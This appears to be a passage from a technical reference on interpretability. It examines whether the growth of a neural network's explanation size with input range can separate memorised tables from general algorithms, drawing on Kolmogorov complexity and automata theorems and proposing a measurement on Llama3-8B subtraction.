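Even if all four are true, slow growth excludes only a table, because some collections of heuristic rules also grow slowly.

### Linear growth without a table

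A lookup table grows in proportion to N if researchers count everything that stores it, including the embedding. But linear growth doesn't prove that there is a table, because an explanation made of boxes that each cover 100 sums also grows linearly. A task can also have a short general solution that takes too long for the network to use.

In *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (2008), Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi prove that this can happen for any computable time limit. They construct an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that one fixed program generates, but any program that prints the first N values within the time limit must be at least N/4 − log₂ N bits long, even if it receives N as input. For a million values, that is about 250,000 bits.

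The fixed program builds the sequence in stages, doubling its length each time. To reach length m, it runs every program shorter than m/2 − log₂ m bits up to the time limit and records their output. It then picks a continuation that none of them printed, so no short, fast program can produce the sequence. The fixed program is extremely slow. At m = 100, it has to run about 2⁴³ programs.

A transformer also performs a fixed number of steps in each pass, so its explanation could grow linearly on a task that a machine allowed more steps could solve with a few lines of code. Column addition is short and fast, so linear growth on addition would be better evidence that the network relies on special cases.

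### Theorems about bounded length

For written programs, mathematicians have proved an exact link between slow growth and the existence of a general algorithm. If a task has yes-or-no answers and its inputs are put in a fixed order, the answers form a sequence of 0s and 1s. Let C(N) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the first N answers. Even if one program solves the whole task, C(N) grows a little, because a program that stops after N answers has to specify N, which takes about log₂ N bits.

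Chaitin (1976), in *Information-theoretic characterizations of recursive infinite strings*, proved the converse. If C(N) never exceeds log₂ N by more than some constant, a single program generates the whole infinite sequence. Vereshchagin (2019), in *Descriptive Complexity of Computable Sequences Revisited*, also states a version due to A. R. Meyer, in which the program receives N as input and its length has to stay below a constant.

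Growth only slightly faster than this no longer guarantees a general program. The standard example is the halting sequence, whose i-th value is 1 if the i-th program eventually stops when given i as input. No program can generate the whole sequence, but a short program can print the first N values if it is given N and a count of how many of the first N programs stop. It runs those N programs side by side until that many have stopped, and the others never will. These two numbers each take at most about log₂ N bits, so C(N) is at most about 2 log₂ N.

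Barzdiņš proved in *Complexity of programs which recognize whether natural numbers not exceeding n belong* (1968) that log₂ N bits beyond N itself are enough for every sequence of this kind. Kummer later found such a sequence for which C(N) comes within a constant of 2 log₂ N infinitely often. For a million inputs, log₂ N is about 20, so the difference between a task that a program can solve and one that no program can solve may be as little as 20 bits.

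It can be smaller still. *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity* (Li and Vitányi, 1995) stretches the halting sequence by inserting 2 zeros after the first value, 4 after the second, 8 after the third and so on. The first million values of the stretched sequence contain only 19 values from the original. Stating how many of the 19 corresponding programs stop takes five bits, yet no program generates the whole stretched sequence. Chaitin's theorem allows for an unknown constant, which depends on the programming language and could easily exceed five bits.

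We can also infer little about the length of the single program from a limit on the length of the programs for each N. Vereshchagin cites a theorem that no computable formula connects the two. For example, for some sequences, programs of about m bits are enough at every N, but a single program for all N needs at least 2^m bits. A program of about 2m bits is enough if it is allowed to fail for finitely many N, but these could include every range anyone has tested.

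### Karp's gap

A similar theorem exists for finite automata, which are much simpler machines. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. In *Automaticity .1. Properties of a Measure of Descriptional Complexity*, Shallit and Breitbart (1996) study how closely such machines can approximate a given task, measured by the smallest number of states an automaton needs to give the right answer on every string up to length L.

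If some finite automaton solves the whole task, the number of states needed to solve it on all strings up to length L eventually stops growing as L increases. If no finite automaton does, the number is at least (L + 3)/2 for infinitely many L, by a theorem of Karp that Shallit (2000) discusses in *Automaticity and Rationality*. There are N = 2^(L+1) − 1 strings of 0s and 1s up to length L, so Karp's bound is only about half of log₂ N.

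The proof uses the fact that if two automata with p and q states differ, they differ on some string of length p + q − 2 or less. Suppose the smallest automaton that works up to length L has p states, and the smallest that works up to length L + 1 has q states, with q larger than p. These automata agree up to length L and differ at L + 1, so L + 1 is at most p + q − 2. Since p is at most q − 1, q must be at least (L + 4)/2, which is Karp's bound for length L + 1. If no automaton solves the whole task, the number of states has to rise infinitely often, and it reaches the bound at each rise.

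One of Shallit's examples is checking whether a string has as many 0s as 1s. An automaton needs L + 1 states to do this for strings of length up to L. Between L = 10 and L = 20, the states increase from 11 to 21, while the strings increase from 2,047 to about 2.1 million. The fitted exponent is 0.09, although no finite automaton can do the task at every length. A machine with a counter could do it at every length with a few fixed parts, so the growth comes from the kind of machine and not from special cases.

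The growth can also change if the machine can guess. For the opposite question, whether the numbers of 0s and 1s differ, a guessing automaton can pick a prime number and track only the remainder when the difference is divided by that prime. It accepts the string if any guess gives a nonzero remainder. For strings of up to a million symbols, the primes from 2 to 19 are enough, and the automaton needs 78 states instead of 1,000,001. A short program can test whether a number is prime, but an automaton that reads the number's binary digits from last to first needs a number of states that grows at least as fast as N^(1/43).

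A transformer cannot loop within one forward pass, so its version of a general algorithm may need a new copy of the same steps for each digit. The premise that an algorithm has bounded length is therefore too strict for transformers, and a transformer whose explanation grows slowly with the input range may still be using an algorithm.

None of these theorems applies to finite data, because they depend on what happens at every N and an experiment always stops at some N. Any finite list of answers can be continued into a sequence that a program can generate, for example by adding zeros forever, and also into one that no program can generate. Similarly, finding that 12 states are necessary at L = 20 satisfies Karp's bound at that length, but a 12-state automaton might still solve the whole task.

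### Whether the count tracks the shortest explanation

If researchers find a faithful explanation with 50 parts, the shortest one has at most 50. A complete count is therefore an upper limit on the size of the shortest explanation, so a flat trend in these counts is stronger evidence than a rising one. A rising trend may only mean that nobody has found a shorter description, for example when features tile a single curve or a formula could generate all the frequencies.

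The length of an explanation can depend heavily on the choice of description, as in the modular-multiplication transformer that Nguyen studied. With the numbers in their usual order, none of its 512 neurons has more than 85% of its Fourier energy (a measure of how strongly each frequency is present) at a single frequency. When the numbers are reordered as powers of a base, 496 neurons do, and the embedding has just four peaks. Someone who hadn't thought of reordering them would have had no sign that a much shorter explanation existed.

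No general procedure can rule out the discovery of a shorter explanation. As Li and Vitányi point out, almost all strings have no description shorter than themselves, but any given proof system can prove this for only finitely many strings. Researchers can therefore show that an explanation is short by presenting it, but usually can't prove that a long explanation is the shortest possible.

A count can also be too low, because a short description may fit the task better than it fits the network. Swaroop tested seven values of n between 61 and 149. At every value, idealised versions of networks that had not yet generalised were much more accurate than the networks themselves. A curve based on those versions could stay flat even though the networks were failing.

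### Beyond the tested range

The most useful results about extrapolation concern learners that always choose the simplest rule consistent with their examples. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) studies how long the examples must be before such a learner is guaranteed to be right on all longer inputs. If the true rule is an automaton with c states, it is enough for the examples to include every string up to length 2c − 2. This is because two different automata with at most c states each must disagree on some string of that length or less. Karp's theorem uses the same fact.

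For c = 10, this means checking 524,287 strings of up to 18 symbols. An automaton that matched the true one on all of these but differed on a longer string would need at least 11 states. The guarantee therefore depends on knowing that neither automaton has more than ten states.

No such guarantee exists for context-free grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules that can describe nested structures such as matching brackets. Chen and colleagues prove that no computable formula gives a sufficient length from the size of the grammar. If one did, a computer could decide whether any two grammars were equivalent by comparing them on all strings up to that length, but no program can decide this for every pair of grammars.

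Chen and colleagues also give bounds for C-RASP, a programming language that describes transformer-like calculations. For one-layer programs, the sufficient length grows at most as T², where T measures the precision of the numbers in the program. For two-layer programs, it grows at most as a power of T, and the exponent can grow in proportion to the number of attention heads.

These results don't transfer easily to a measured growth curve. The learner in the theorems has to match every example exactly, while an explanation of a network may be only 90% faithful. Ordinary training also doesn't guarantee the simplest rule. Most importantly, the size of an explanation on a tested range doesn't limit what the rest of the network does outside that range. A network with 8 billion parameters is large enough to contain a separate rule that applies only above 1,000, so even a mechanism that grows slowly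 within the trained range can fail on longer numbers.

### A logarithm or a small power?

Even within the tested range, it can be hard to tell which growth law fits. In the modular-addition networks that McCracken and colleagues trained, the number of frequencies rose roughly as the logarithm of n. The table below compares ln n with a power law that has the same values at both ends of the tested range. The power law grows as n^0.23, or N^0.11:

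| n | ln n | Power law through n = 7 and n = 4,013 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 27 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 168 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 977 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| 4,013 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 29.3 |

Within the tested range, the two curves never differ by much more than one frequency. They separate clearly only far outside that range, and a network for n = 1,000,000 would have to handle a trillion pairs.

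A power law can closely fit logarithmic data, so a high R² for the logarithm doesn't show that the growth is logarithmic. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers at 11 values of n. If the counts at those values were exactly ln n, the best-fitting power law would still have an R² of 0.97 and would be within about 0.7 of every count. With an added constant, the fit can be even closer. A curve of the form a + b · n^0.05 can stay within about a quarter of a frequency of ln n over the whole range. Smaller exponents can make the fit arbitrarily close, so the data can set an upper limit on the exponent but can never show that the growth is exactly logarithmic.

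Averaging over many networks would reduce random variation enough to detect a difference of one frequency, but other changes could also produce a difference of that size. Between n = 7 and n = 4,013, McCracken and colleagues reduced the transformers' learning rate 25-fold and their weight decay about 17-fold. They also set the width to the smallest power of 2 above n, so it rose from 8 to 4,096.

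It is also impossible to keep all the settings the same as n grows. Swaroop trained every network on 30% of the pairs, which is about 1,116 pairs at n = 61 but 6,660 at n = 149. Only the networks at n = 61 failed to reach near-perfect accuracy, and Swaroop suspects that they had too few examples. Using the same number of examples for every n would avoid this, but then the share of pairs would fall as n grew.

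The best reason to prefer the logarithm is McCracken and colleagues' theorem, which predicts it from the way the networks add angles. The choice matters little for identifying the mechanism, since a table would have grown about 330,000-fold over the same range. A researcher with only the counts could rule out the table but could not tell whether the network used waves, digits or remainders.

### When a network runs out of neurons

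A single trained network has a fixed number of neurons, so its within-network curve must eventually flatten. Nikankin and colleagues explained Llama3-8B's arithmetic on 90,601 sums with 3,200 of the roughly 229,000 neurons in the last 16 layers. If the number needed grew in proportion to N, all 229,000 or so would be in use at about 6.5 million sums, or operands up to about 2,550. Beyond that point, the curve would be flat for any mechanism.

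Suppose the model could read every number as one token, and someone then measured only the ranges up to 300 and up to 10,000. They would find an exponent of 0.61, even though the explanation had grown linearly until there were no more neurons to add. Measuring a third range in between would show that the growth had slowed.

A network that runs out of neurons should also start giving wrong answers, but a faithfulness measure can fail to show this. For example, a network might add all pairs of numbers below 100 correctly and get every other sum wrong. When the range grows from 100 to 1,000, its accuracy falls from 100% to 1%. If 50 neurons reproduce all the correct answers, they account for the network's full performance on both ranges, so S stays at 50 and α is 0 even though the network cannot add larger numbers.

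Testing only problems that the network answers correctly doesn't help, because in this example the same 10,000 sums would remain at both ranges and N would not grow. A flat within-network curve is evidence about the mechanism only over the range where the network answers correctly. Researchers should report accuracy at each range and stop the curve where accuracy drops.

### Mechanisms compatible with each kind of growth

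The same growth can come from very different mechanisms, and sometimes from the way researchers count. The table lists the main possibilities for addition and similar tasks, with a check that would help to separate them:

| Growth of S | Compatible mechanisms | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | A procedure with a loop; angle addition with one frequency; a network that has run out of neurons or fails on the new inputs | Accuracy on the new inputs |
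| Logarithmic, or a power of log N | A copy of the procedure for each digit; angle addition with a few frequencies; rules about remainders; a table stored in an embedding that nobody counted | Count the embedding, then remove single parts and see which answers change |
| Fractional power of N | Rules for ranges of results; a fixed set of rules plus a growing one; angle addition with every frequency; a table in networks that get wider, counted in neurons | Look for one formula that generates all the parts |
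| Linear, with far fewer parts than inputs | Boxes; a rule with a fixed share of exceptions; a curve divided into tiles of fixed width | See whether the parts are separate facts or pieces of one shape |

A network can also use an algorithm even though its explanation grows linearly. If the network has a rule and a list of exceptions, the exponent approaches 1 even when the rule handles nearly all of the inputs. To test for such a rule, a researcher would have to remove the parts that store the exceptions and check whether the other answers stayed correct.

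### A proposed measurement

The measurement described here is this reference's own proposal, and it would combine a growth curve with a test of whether an explanation found on small numbers also works on larger ones. Subtraction in Llama3-8B would be a good first case, because every non-negative answer fits in one token for operands up to 1,000. With largest operands of 30, 100, 300 and 1,000, there would be 496, 5,151, 45,451 and 501,501 usable pairs. That would give four points within a single network, spanning three powers of ten in the number of pairs.

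At each range, researchers would rank the neurons by importance and find the smallest number that reaches 90% faithfulness on problems they had not used for the ranking. They would repeat this at 80% and 95%, since an exponent that changed a lot with the threshold would not identify a mechanism. They would always take the averages for mean ablation from the widest range. They would also report how many of the problems the full model answers correctly.

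The ranking needs enough problems to detect rules that rarely apply. If a rule applies to 1% of the inputs, a random sample of 100 problems has a 37% chance of missing it. A wider range could have more such rules, so using 100 problems for every range might make the curve look too flat. Researchers could keep doubling the number of problems until S stopped changing.

They would then test the explanation found with operands up to 100 on problems with larger operands, without adding any neurons. The layers that represent the operands would run as usual, so the test would concern only how the model calculates the answer. Two problems show how the mechanisms should differ. In 926 − 868 = 58, the operands are large but the result is small, while in 926 − 68 = 858 the result is large too.

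| Mechanism | Expected α | 926 − 868 = 58 | 926 − 68 = 858 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same parts at every range | 0 | Right | Right |
| Separate digits, or waves with periods up to 100 | Near 0 | Last two digits right, hundreds digit uncertain | Last two digits right, hundreds digit uncertain |
| Rules for ranges of results | About 1/2 | Right | Wrong |
| Boxes or a lookup table | About 1 | Wrong | Wrong |

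If the model uses a mixture of mechanisms, the results on individual problems would show which part of the answer fails. For example, last-digit rules would still apply to 926 − 68 even if the rules for the size of the result were missing. Researchers could then add the neurons found at the next range and see which errors disappear.

Before trusting the curve, researchers would need to check that the method gives the expected exponent for networks whose mechanism they already know. One control would be a small transformer that has memorised subtraction problems with randomly shuffled answers. The full table up to 1,000 holds about 5 million bits. Storing it would take between 1.4 and 6.4 million parameters at the rates of 3.6 and 0.785 bits per parameter from earlier experiments, so a 10-million-parameter network should be large enough.

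The memorising network might not show an exponent of 1. If it spread every entry over most of its neurons, an explanation of even the smallest range would include nearly all of them, and the curve would be flat. A flat curve in Llama would then not rule out memorisation, and researchers would have to count something other than neurons.

Researchers would set the weights of other control networks by hand, making some subtract by adding angles and others by using rules for ranges of results. The method should find little growth in the networks that add angles and an exponent near 1/2 in those that use rules. Trained networks would be less suitable, because they rarely follow a formula exactly. When Sager and colleagues fitted the angle-addition formula to the scores of their networks at n = 31, it explained 57% of the variation under ordinary training and 90% under a different learning rule.

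Sager and colleagues also used a check that would be useful at every range. They ranked frequencies by weight strength, without test data, and compared keeping the top few with keeping the same number chosen at random, averaged over 20 random selections per network. In Llama, the check would compare ranked neurons with randomly selected ones. If the random neurons worked nearly as well, S would depend mainly on how many neurons the model needs to function at all, and we could learn little about arithmetic from its growth.

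Finally, researchers should fit the growth laws to the three smaller ranges and publish a prediction for 1,000 before measuring it. Logarithmic growth and a constant explanation would predict numbers of neurons too similar to tell apart, so researchers would have to use the tests on individual problems to distinguish them. Above 1,000, Llama3-8B splits numbers into several tokens and may calculate differently, so extending the curve would require a new set of measurements.
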